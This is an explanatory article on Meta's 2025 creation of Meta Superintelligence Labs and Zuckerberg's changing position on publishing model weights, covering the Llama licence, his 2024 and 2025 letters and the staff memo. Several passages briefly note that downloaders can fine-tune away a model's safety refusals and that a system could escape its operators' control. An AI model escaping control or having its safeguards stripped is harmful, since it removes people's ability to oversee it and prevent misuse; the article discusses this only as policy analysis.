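# The 2025 launch of Meta Superintelligence Labs and its caution about open-sourcing superintelligence

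## What had Meta promised about open models before June 2025?

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) comprises all of Meta's AI model, product and research teams. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. In his letter "Personal Superintelligence", published on 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote that because of its risks Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

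The remark attracted notice because Meta had, since 2023, let outsiders download its Llama language models and run them on their own machines. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, wrote the next day that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026, and nobody outside Meta could download it. Meta then published two models for download, Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October, but kept another October model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Zuckerberg's statements before June 2025 were more hedged than Meta's reputation for openness suggested, which matters when judging whether the letter began a retreat.

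### Weights, and what a download hands over

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers run through enormous quantities of text and adjust the weights slightly each time the model predicts the next word badly. To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights to produce a likely next word, adds that word to the text and repeats the process. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, came in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights (engineers usually call them parameters). At two bytes per weight, a common way of storing them, the files are about 16, 140 and 810 gigabytes. The smallest fits on a laptop, while the largest fits on an ordinary hard disk but needs a server full of specialised chips to run.

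Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own products or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download, usually under a licence with conditions.

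When a customer uses a model through an API, every question goes to the developer, who can read it, refuse it, charge for it, cut the customer off, or replace the model. Someone who downloads a model chooses the machine it runs on and who sees the traffic. In Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a page for developers, the company tells users of downloaded Llama models that it "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs" unless they give them to Meta or publish them. This matters to a hospital or a bank with confidential records, but it also means that Meta cannot watch for misuse.

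Anyone who downloads the model can also change it. Fine-tuning means training it further on one's own examples, so that it writes in a house style or knows a firm's products. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, that distillation yields a model with 90 or 95% of the large model's intelligence at a tenth of the size, though he cited no measurement for these round numbers. Sellers of closed models also offer some fine-tuning through their APIs, but on their own terms and, as Zuckerberg complained in 2024, generally not for their biggest models.

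Developers typically fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune those refusals away. In an earlier interview, *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3* (April 2024), Patel raised this problem with Zuckerberg, using the example of a future model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. He asked how Meta would mitigate that if somebody could just train the ability back in. Zuckerberg answered, "That's true," and added that people acting in bad faith would "try to strip out all the bad stuff".

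A developer also cannot take a release back. Meta lets every recipient pass copies on, so even a complete record of its own downloads would not show where the files are, and the files contain no mechanism for turning them off. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets Meta end the rights of a user who breaches the terms, and that user must then delete the files. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property also loses the licence. Nothing in the agreement lets Meta end the licence of a user who has complied with it. Meta can stop distributing new copies, and it has done so with Llama 3.1 70B. Its FAQ recommends Llama 3.3 70B to developers who can no longer find the older model on the download page, but anyone who had already downloaded that model can keep running it.

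Meta can change its policy for the next model whenever it likes, but whatever it has already published stays available. Any condition it puts on openness can therefore only affect models it hasn't yet released.

### The Llama licence and the words "open source"

Meta called all this "open source", and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected to the term from Llama 2 onwards. The OSI is the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, the standard programmers generally use to decide whether a software licence is open source. Under the definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavour, meaning particular uses (point 6).

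The Llama licence is mostly generous. Anyone who accepts it may use, copy, distribute and modify the model without paying royalties, and owns the modifications they make. In return, they must include a copy of the licence when they distribute the model, display the words "Built with Llama", and put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they build with its help and distribute. The dispute concerns two further terms.

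The user-number limit excludes very large companies. If the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before a model's release, the company must request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, and has no rights to the model without one. Meta introduced the limit with Llama 2 in July 2023, when Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. Meta kept it in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and for Llama 4. Because only the month before release counts, a start-up that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights to the version it has and needs Meta's permission only for a newer one.

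Zuckerberg told Patel that the limit was there because Meta should get a share of the revenue if Microsoft or Amazon resold Llama through their cloud services. He said that "we just want them to come talk to us" and that Meta already had such deals with basically all the major cloud companies.

The acceptable-use policy applies to everyone else. The Llama 3 version bans military and nuclear applications, espionage, weapons development, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other uses. The infrastructure ban even covers an electricity company that wants help managing a city's grid, an example Meta gives in its FAQ. From Llama 3.2 onwards, Meta also withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals living in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Europeans may still use products that others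 have built on these models. Both the Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal by design, so under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* developers living in the EU had no licence to build on either.

It is hard to know how far people obey these bans. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models examined ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published their lists of prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, according to the center's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). A company that sells access through an API can check its logs, but Meta has no logs for a downloaded model.

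The Open Source Initiative (OSI) held that either of the two terms alone disqualified the licence as open source. Responding to Llama 2 in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It defended the rule against restricting uses by arguing that nobody can know beforehand what a technology will be useful for, and that Linux, the free operating system, ended up in medical devices and rockets because no licence prevented it. A year later, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI repeated the charge against Llama 3 and called Meta's use of the term "open washing". It also wrote that the newer licences excluded anyone in the EU from the model, which was an overstatement because the exclusion covered only the multimodal versions.

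Zuckerberg answered the criticism in his second interview with Patel. He said that Meta had "basically pioneered the open-source LLM thing", that it was spending many billions of dollars on training, and that it seemed reasonable to ask companies of its own size to have a conversation first. He said he heard the complaint from "open-source purists", not from companies that wanted to use the model. He may well have been right about the demand, but he had no answer on the definition of open source. In its own FAQ, Meta does not say yes to the question of whether Llama models are open source, and instead describes a "bespoke commercial license".

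Stricter definitions of open-source AI also require enough information to rebuild the system, which involves the training data and training code as well as the weights. Llama doesn't meet that standard either. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Meta described Llama 4's data as a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, such as public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Nobody could reconstruct the model from that description. Meta had been giving away weights, with conditions, so "open-weight" is the accurate term for every Llama model it published.

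### The Llama models, 2023 to April 2025

Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 for non-commercial use by researchers who applied for access, but the weights leaked publicly within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 under a licence that also let most businesses use it. Meta released the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, while the 405-billion version was still in training, and released that one as part of Llama 3.1 on 23 July. Llama 3.2 added image understanding in September, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was the last release of the year. With Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta released the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and only previewed a much larger one, Behemoth (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026).

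### The argument of the 2024 letter

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for this policy in a public letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which accompanied the release of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. In the early days of high-performance computing, he wrote, each large technology company developed its own closed version of the Unix operating system, but Linux, whose code anyone could modify, overtook them all. He expected AI to develop the same way, with Llama in the role of Linux. He wrote that Llama 2 had been a generation behind the best models and that Llama 3 was competitive with them, and he expected Llama to lead from the following year.

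Zuckerberg began with the benefits to developers. He argued that organisations have different needs, so they want to fine-tune and distil their own models. They do not want to depend on a supplier that can alter the model, change its terms or stop serving it, and many hold data that they cannot send to another company's servers. They also want a low price, and Zuckerberg claimed that developers could run the 405-billion-parameter model on their own infrastructure for roughly half the cost of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lastly, they want to invest in whatever becomes the long-term standard. Most of these benefits come from having the weights, so they apply to any good open-weight model, whoever publishes it.

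Zuckerberg also had to explain how open models would benefit Meta, which was paying for the training. He began by complaining that Apple, whose phones run Meta's apps, had limited what Meta could build through its rules and fees. In April he had told Patel more bluntly that Apple had refused to allow several features Meta wanted to launch. He feared that a handful of companies would similarly control the APIs for AI and decide what everyone else could make.

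In the letter, Zuckerberg also explained why Meta would give its model away. To stay good over many generations, Llama needed an ecosystem of tools, efficiency improvements and chips designed with it in mind, and it would get one only if many others used it. Releasing any single model would give up little advantage, because competitors would soon have something as good. Publishing the weights would not undercut Meta's revenue, as it would for OpenAI or Anthropic, because Meta earned its money from advertising in its apps, not from selling access to models. Zuckerberg ended this argument with Meta's record. His favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published the designs of its servers and data centres. The industry standardised on them, suppliers built to them in volume, and prices fell, which he told Patel had saved Meta billions of dollars. He reckoned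 that if outsiders found a way to run Llama 10% more cheaply, that could save billions again.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about Meta's business, which described the present and could stop being true if the company's sources of income changed. Even in 2024 the claim needed some qualification, because Meta wanted a revenue share from the cloud companies, though Zuckerberg told Patel that he did not know how significant the sums would be and that they were "not the main thing that we're doing".

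In the last part of the letter, Zuckerberg made the safety case for open models, treating unintended and deliberate harm separately. He argued that openness would help prevent unintended harm, from bad medical advice to a system escaping its operators' control, because many people could examine and test the models, as they can with open software. To counter deliberate harm by small groups with few computers, he relied on institutions that would run the same generation of models on far more hardware and so keep those groups in check. As for large states, he argued that closing the models would not keep them from China, because its spies were capable and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. He thought secrecy would mostly deprive universities, start-ups and small businesses. He wanted Meta to test its models before release and to measure the danger against what a person could already find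 with a search engine.

Zuckerberg's safety argument for open models came from a worry about concentrated power, which he had described at more length in April. He told Patel that he stayed up at night worrying that an untrustworthy actor, whether a hostile government or a company, might have a far stronger AI than anyone else. He argued that widely shared AI would let the world strengthen its defences together, just as banks and hospitals all receive the same security fix.

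The argument depends on attack and defence resembling each other. In software security they more or less do, because a defender with a stronger model finds the holes first. Patel asked what would follow if biological weapons were different, and one person with a capable model might do damage that no amount of computing on the other side could undo. Zuckerberg did not dispute the possibility. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," he said, and he suggested leaving certain knowledge out of the training data. A sufficiently bad actor would be a risk if no other AI could balance them. Zuckerberg therefore knew of this weakness in the general argument for openness three months before he published it.

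### The conditions Zuckerberg had already attached

The letter reads as a declaration of policy. In interviews that year, with someone asking follow-up questions, Zuckerberg was a good deal more careful.

On 18 January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta was bringing its two main AI groups closer together to pursue general intelligence. Fortune (2024) treated this as a bid to catch up with OpenAI. According to the video's caption, which VentureBeat quoted, the long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" and make it widely available. "Responsibly" was a vague term, but he explained it a little in an interview The Verge published the same day. He said Meta would "generally want to lean towards open source" for as long as that "makes sense and is the safe and responsible thing to do". His reason for promising no more was that "you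 don't want to be locked into doing something because you said you would."

That answer contains two tests, safety and whether openness "makes sense", and the second leaves room for financial motives. In the same conversation, Zuckerberg criticized rivals who had become secretive. He allowed that some of them were sincerely worried about safety, but said "it's a hell of a thing how much it lines up with the strategy". That suspicion is fair, and readers could reasonably apply it to his own later statements.

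Zuckerberg stated the conditions most exactly in the April interview with Patel. He volunteered the first, saying that Meta was very much in favour of open source, but "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He added that if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of", and Meta felt that it was "not responsible to open source it, then we won't". He thought that nobody should be dogmatic about it and that Meta should reconsider the question with each release.

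Patel asked what such a change might be, if Meta found one while training Llama 4 or Llama 5. Zuckerberg declined to list forbidden abilities. He said that any product can behave badly, and that this is acceptable as long as its maker can do something about it; the question was "what things would we not be able to mitigate". This principle is sensible but hard to apply to open weights, because downloaders can remove the mitigations, as he accepted minutes later. Taken strictly, it would bar Meta from publishing any model whose safety depended on its refusals, but Zuckerberg did not take it that far. He said that researchers outside Meta would help find the problems and that Meta would make its assessment, and added, "for the foreseeable future I'm optimistic we will be able to".

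Later in the same interview, Patel asked whether Meta would publish a model that cost $10 billion to train if it were perfectly safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He pointed out that Meta published its infrastructure but not its products, and had never released the code for Instagram. He would reconsider if the model became "more of the product itself", though he saw no sign of this yet. The decision would then be "a trickier economic calculation", since Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity.

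This second exception has had less attention than the first. The July 2024 letter's argument that open models serve Meta's interests depends on the model being infrastructure, like a server design. The exception, which Zuckerberg had described that April, covers the case where it isn't.

Patel also wanted Meta to put its safety condition in writing, as other laboratories had done by publishing rules under which a particular finding would stop a release. "That's a fair point on the existential risk side," Zuckerberg replied, but he considered fraud and violence more pressing harms for the current models and probably the next generation or two. Meta published such rules, its Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025.

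Zuckerberg knew that people doubted Meta's commitment to openness. While discussing the emperor Augustus, he said that Romans had understood peace as the interval before the enemy's next attack, and that investors saw Meta's openness the same way, as "the temporary time between which you're making things proprietary". He gave this as an example of how hard people find it to imagine a new way of working.

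By spring 2025, after the launch of Llama 4, the emphasis had moved to competition. Other companies were now publishing strong open-weight models, among them the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose licence had far fewer conditions than Llama's. In the second interview, Patel asked whether Meta might leave open models to these companies, and Zuckerberg said he did not trust them to continue. He argued that some published weights only because of pressure from Meta, and that Android, which began as open source, had grown steadily more closed once it had no open rival. He said he would "reevaluate the strategy" if developers began to avoid Llama because of its licence, which if anything suggested looser terms. He also said, without attaching any conditions, that Meta usually built models to suit its own needs "and then we open-source it" for the benefit of others.

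### The position at the end of May 2025

These statements bound Meta to different degrees. A commitment is something Meta had promised to do. An intention is something Zuckerberg said he expected or hoped to do. A general argument is a claim about why openness is good, and it does not oblige anyone to do anything.

| Statement | Kind | Models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama licences, July 2023 to April 2025 | Commitment, legally binding | Llama 2, 3 and 4 models already published | Companies above 700 million users; prohibited uses; EU-based licensees for multimodal models |
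| Instagram post and Verge interview, January 2024 | Intention | Future general intelligence | Only while safe, responsible and sensible |
| Plan to publish the 405-billion Llama 3, April 2024 | Intention, carried out in July 2024 | One named model | "Hopefully" |
| Interview with Patel, April 2024 | Intention | Future Llama models | Dangers that Meta cannot mitigate; no benefit to Meta; the model becoming the product |
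| The 2024 letter: Meta's dedication to open source AI | Public commitment to a policy, not legally binding | No future model by name | None set out as a condition |
| The 2024 letter: benefits to developers, Meta and the world | General argument | Open models as a class | Assumes that Meta does not live by selling model access |
| Interview with Patel, spring 2025 | Intention | A small Llama 4 model and one for reasoning, besides Behemoth | Dates left vague |

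Only the commitment in the first row gave anyone an enforceable right, and it covered models that people already had. For models after Llama 4, Meta had only a policy, which Zuckerberg had announced with conviction but without saying how capable a model it would cover. His exceptions were broad. In the April 2024 interview, he did not specify when a danger would become impossible to mitigate, or how much of Meta's income would have to depend on a model before it counted as the product, and he would decide both.

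The policy had also been little tested. In July 2024 Zuckerberg called the 405-billion-parameter Llama a frontier-level model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, but in the spring of 2025 he described the unreleased Behemoth to Patel as "our first model that's sort of at the frontier". If the second description is right, Meta had never published the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, and had never faced the choice that his conditions were about. Meta could have kept its next model closed in June 2025 without breaking a specific promise, though this would have gone against two years of practice and a public letter that it had invited developers to rely on.

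## What did the June 2025 memo set up, and what did it promise?

Zuckerberg wrote the memo twelve weeks after the launch of Llama 4, which had disappointed developers. The largest version of Llama 4 was late, and Meta had just spent $14.3 billion on a deal that brought in a new head of AI. In the memo, Zuckerberg set up an organisation and named its leaders and first recruits. He also made a few statements about future models that readers can now check, but he did not mention open source.

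### Llama 4 and the benchmark dispute

Ahmed Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, announced the Llama 4 models Scout and Maverick on 5 April 2025 in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. Al-Dahle called Maverick the best multimodal model in its class and cited its score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that rates models by having visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. That score put Maverick in second place.

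Al-Dahle's post disclosed that an "experimental chat version" had earned that score. Meta published the weights of a different version, which Codersera's *Why Llama 4 Is a Disaster* says ranked only about 32nd on the same leaderboard. Developers who downloaded Maverick therefore got a noticeably weaker chatbot than the one in the ranking.

Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, gave some support to the complaint about versions. According to Codersera, he told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark does not settle whether the training data contained the answers.

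Meta was also behind on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had them, but Meta had none, as Fortune noted when it published the memo.

### The delays to Behemoth

Behemoth was supposed to show that Meta could compete with the best models. Lockwood's *Llama 4* lists it at about 2 trillion parameters, five times as many as Maverick. Both models use only some of their parameters for each word, 288 billion in Behemoth and 17 billion in Maverick. Al-Dahle claimed in April, while Meta was still training Behemoth, that it already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

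Meta first planned to launch Behemoth that month at LlamaCon, its developer conference. It then moved the date to June, and by mid-May to the autumn or later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. These dates were internal, and Nusca (2025) noted in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to one. He also relayed the Journal's report that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress.

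### The Scale AI deal

Zuckerberg had begun looking for outside advice in April. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises an October 2026 podcast in which he and Alexandr Wang, the co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, described what followed. Zuckerberg rang Wang and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place, which advised hiring a small number of exceptional researchers and being willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg recalled that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4" and that he was prepared to rebuild the team.

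The two men told this story eighteen months later, in a week when they had a new model to promote, so their account may simplify what happened, but it matches what Meta did next. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels data that other companies use to train their models, valuing the whole company at about $29 billion. Wang, who was 28, left Scale to join Meta.

Fortune reported that Meta had also tried and failed to buy the AI search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He was losing people to Meta at the time and had reason to make the offers sound extravagant.

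### What the memo set up

MSL brought together Meta's product teams, the "foundations" teams that built Llama, and the company's long-established research lab, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). Zuckerberg also added a new lab for the next generation of models.

Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Zuckerberg called him the most impressive founder of his generation. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*, wrote that Wang was not a computer scientist and that Meta's researchers might resent the choice. Nat Friedman was to "partner with Alex to lead MSL" and take charge of AI products and applied research. Friedman had run GitHub, the website where programmers share code, and then an investment firm, and had sat on a Meta advisory group for a year.

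Zuckerberg then named eleven other recruits and described what each had worked on. Seven had come from OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao. Jack Rae and Pei Sun had worked on Google's Gemini models. Joel Pobar came from Anthropic and had earlier spent eleven years at Meta. Johan Schalkwyk, a former Google engineer, had led the technical work on Maya, a voice assistant from the start-up Sesame.

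By Zuckerberg's descriptions, eight of the eleven hires had helped build reasoning models, which Meta lacked. Most of them were also best known for their work on closed models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini. They were used to laboratories that did not publish the weights of their best models, but we can't infer from this what any of them thought Meta should do.

The new lab was to work "in parallel" with the teams improving Llama. Zuckerberg described it as a "small talent-dense effort", which closely follows Wang's advice in April. He said he was still choosing its members, some from Meta's existing AI teams. By August people at Meta were calling it TBD Lab, for "to be determined", according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*.

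### What became of Llama 4.1 and 4.2

Zuckerberg told staff that he was excited about the progress planned for Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and that Meta was "committed to continuing to build out these models". He gave no dates and did not say that Meta would release either model, with or without its weights. He justified the work by saying that Llama powered the Meta AI assistant, which had more than a billion monthly users. Meta could have kept this commitment by using the new versions only in its own products.

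Meta released neither model. *Life After Llama* identifies Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026, as Meta's first new model since the reorganisation, which means Meta did not release the Llama 4 reasoning model that Zuckerberg had told Patel about in the spring either. Meta seems never to have announced that it was cancelling any of them.

The Llama team belonged to a group called AGI Foundations, which Meta had created only in May. In August Wang dissolved the group and moved the team's members to the product, infrastructure and FAIR teams, according to Glover (2025) in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. She noted that he did not mention TBD Lab as a destination. Zuckerberg had set up that lab to build Llama's successor. It now oversaw Meta's large language models, including Llama, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups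 in latest restructuring*, which cited Bloomberg.

By 19 August, only seven weeks after the memo, Meta was also considering using other companies' models in its products, according to a New York Times report summarised in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Zuckerberg may have meant what he wrote about Llama until the new recruits changed his mind. Or he may have been trying to be kind to a team he already intended to break up, as his recollection of April 2025 suggests. Meta might also have sensibly wanted to keep its old line of models going until it knew that the new one worked.

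### The frontier, and superintelligence for everyone

The new lab's research was meant "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". Muse Spark appeared a little over nine months after the memo. Shortly before its release, Axios' *Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) cited sources who said Meta knew its new models might not match its rivals' across the board. *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* called Muse Spark the company's "most credible AI model yet", a comparison only with Meta's earlier models.

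Witman reported that the lab's first model that Meta itself calls frontier-class, Muse Wonder, came in October 2026. That was fifteen months after the memo, which roughly matches "a year or so" if one accepts Meta's description. Zuckerberg had not said how to measure the frontier.

"Personal superintelligence for everyone" was harder to check because Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence, and journalists who wrote about the memo that day described it differently. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025) described systems that complete tasks as well as humans or better, while Goldman wrote of an intelligence vastly beyond humans in virtually all domains. A model could meet the first description years before the second.

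The memo's phrase "for everyone" is about access. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had argued that open models would spread AI's benefits widely. In the memo, he wrote instead about Meta's experience with products that reach billions of people, and about its AI glasses. The closest Meta has come so far to delivering on the promise is the Muse app, a personal assistant it launched in the United States in September 2026. The launch didn't require anyone outside Meta to have the model's weights, and people downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to figures that Witman cites.

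Zuckerberg quickly kept one smaller promise, that more recruits would arrive in the coming weeks. By mid-August, Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from rivals, including over 20 from OpenAI, Glover reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Meta then froze hiring.

### The July report of a closed successor

On 14 July 2025, two weeks after the memo, the New York Times reported that a few of the lab's top members, including Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The report, reprinted by the Bangkok Post as *Meta’s superintelligence lab weighs a major strategy shift* (2025), cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Investing.com's summary, *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), adds that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. The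 teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests after Zuckerberg announced MSL. The talks were preliminary, and any change would need Zuckerberg's approval.

The lab was discussing two separate decisions, whether to drop Behemoth and whether to make its successor closed. Meta could have dropped a weak model and still published the weights of the next one. The summary gives Behemoth's performance as the reason for delaying it, but no reason for making its successor closed. The Times called Behemoth Meta's most powerful open source model, but Meta had only planned to publish its weights.

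A Meta spokesperson answered that "our position on open source AI is unchanged". The spokesperson said Meta planned to keep releasing leading open source models, had not released everything it developed in the past, and expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models". The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted the full reply in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* and dismissed it as spin. He thought a closed model from the new lab would be a massive change from the 2024 letter, though perhaps the right one. He guessed that Meta would keep its most advanced models closed and publish some older and smaller ones.

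Zuckerberg had told Patel in April 2024 that he had not committed to releasing everything, which supports the spokesperson's claim. But Siegler was right that the emphasis had changed, because a reader of the 2024 letter would not have expected Meta to describe its policy as a mix a year later.

By 19 August Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and started a new model from scratch, according to the Times article that Slashdot summarised. By April 2026 Meta had still not released Behemoth or given a timetable for it, Codersera wrote. Outsiders never got Llama 4.1 or Llama 4.2 either.

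### What the memo's silence can show

The memo that Fortune published does not contain the words "open source" or "open weights", and Zuckerberg did not discuss licences or downloads in it. An obvious place to do so was near the end, where he explained why Meta was "uniquely positioned" to deliver superintelligence. He cited its money for computing power, its experience with products, its lead in AI glasses and a company structure that let it act boldly. A year earlier, he might well have also cited the developers who built on Llama.

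Zuckerberg may also have written the memo for readers beyond its addressees. Fortune and Bloomberg obtained it the day he sent it, and the head of a company that size has to expect leaks. Siegler noticed a similar omission two weeks later in a public post by Zuckerberg about the superintelligence project.

But leaving out open-sourcing doesn't show that Zuckerberg had turned against it. The memo was about who would work for whom, and it also left out safety, advertising and the terms on which Meta would sell or share anything. His staff already knew that Meta published its Llama models, so he had no need to tell them if he intended to continue. If he was undecided, he had good reason not to raise the subject while recruiting people from closed laboratories.

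Zuckerberg's comments on particular models were a poor predictor of which ones would survive. Meta dropped Behemoth, which he hadn't mentioned, but Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which he had praised, disappeared as well. What the memo left out is therefore at most weak evidence that openness had become a lower priority for him. The discussion reported in July is better evidence of a possible change, because it concerned a specific decision about a model's weights.

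### Who decided about openness

Zuckerberg did not say in the memo who would decide whether to publish a model. The reorganisations that followed put most of the people with a say in that decision under Wang. In August Wang divided MSL into TBD Lab, FAIR, a products and applied research group, and an infrastructure group. Glover found that Friedman, who was supposed to lead MSL with Wang, now reported to him, as did LeCun and Rob Fergus, the other head of FAIR. Wang also wanted FAIR, which had previously worked more like a university department, to feed its research directly into TBD Lab's training runs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the other groups and spared TBD Lab.

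LeCun's position matters most here because he was Meta's best-known advocate of open models. The Bangkok Post text quotes his prediction that "the platform that will win will be the open one." He left in November 2025. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* attributes his departure to his refusal to report to Wang, but Glover found that he had already been reporting to Wang since August. Neither account gives openness as his reason. Meta still lost a senior person who could be expected to argue for publishing the weights.

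Wang could not settle the matter himself, because the policy needed Zuckerberg's approval, according to the July 2025 report. He complained to colleagues about Zuckerberg's "tight grip" on the AI work, according to reports that NDTV collected in March 2026. NDTV also described his dispute with two long-serving executives, Andrew Bosworth and Chris Cox. Wang wanted to focus on catching up with Google and OpenAI, while they wanted products that used data from Facebook and Instagram. By April 2026 Wang was the executive explaining the policy. He had indicated that some of the largest new models would remain proprietary, Axios reported.

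## What does the July 2025 letter say about open source?

On the morning of 30 July 2025, a month after the memo, Zuckerberg published a letter of about 600 words on Meta's website, titled *Personal Superintelligence*. Meta announced its quarterly results that afternoon. Unlike the memo, the letter mentions open source, though only once, in a four-sentence paragraph. The words "Llama" and "model" do not appear in it.

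### The argument about who directs superintelligence

Zuckerberg opened the letter by writing that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He assumed somebody would build it and asked what people would direct it towards. Two hundred years ago, he wrote, 90% of people farmed to survive, and technology had since left people freer to choose their own pursuits. He expected superintelligence to continue the trend, but thought the abundance it produced would probably matter less than everyone having their own AI to help them reach their goals, make things and be better friends.

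He contrasted this with the aim of unnamed "others in the industry", who, he wrote, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead put the power in people's hands. He expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears, and he thought the rest of the decade would probably determine which path the technology took.

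The contrast is weaker than it looks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the newsletter Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, pointed out that "everyone" includes business owners, who will use their personal superintelligence to automate other people's work if they can. Transformer added that the abundance could only come from automating work. Zuckerberg could reply that it still matters whether millions of people or a few companies control the technology, even if many jobs disappear either way. His argument depends on that point, but he did not make it in the letter.

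Zuckerberg's worry about central control would also have been an argument for open weights. Publishing a system's weights is the most direct way to prevent such control, since the developer gives up its say over how people use the system. In 2024 he had argued that open source would stop a small number of companies from concentrating power. He still worried about central control in the 2025 letter, but the only means of distribution he described was Meta's ability to deliver technology "to billions of people across our products".

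### The open-source passage, sentence by sentence

Zuckerberg began the paragraph by writing that the "benefits of superintelligence" should be shared as broadly as possible. He referred to benefits rather than models, and people can get some of the benefits of AI without having any weights. They might ask a free assistant in WhatsApp for help with homework, or take a drug that an AI helped to find. He also did not say who would do the sharing. He had written about benefits in 2024 too, in a passage that Nolan quoted the day after the new letter, but there he said that open source would give more people access to "the benefits and opportunities of AI".

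He continued, "That said, superintelligence will raise novel safety concerns." He did not describe these concerns, but how much it would help to keep the weights private depends on which ones he meant. Open weights make it easier for a malicious person to build a weapon with a model's help. But a system could also escape its operators' control on Meta's own servers, so keeping the weights private solves only part of that problem.

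Nolan listed among the risks the possibility that AI becomes "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". The phrase comes from the letter's next paragraph, where Zuckerberg again contrasted personal empowerment with automation. He did not offer this possibility as a reason to withhold weights, and his own argument about central control would make it a reason for publishing the weights.

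Most people quoted the third sentence, in which Zuckerberg wrote that "we" would need to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say how the two duties were related, so Meta could decide that it can safely publish any model whose risks it has mitigated, or that some models should stay closed whatever the mitigations. The word "choose" is the letter's only hint that Meta would keep publishing weights.

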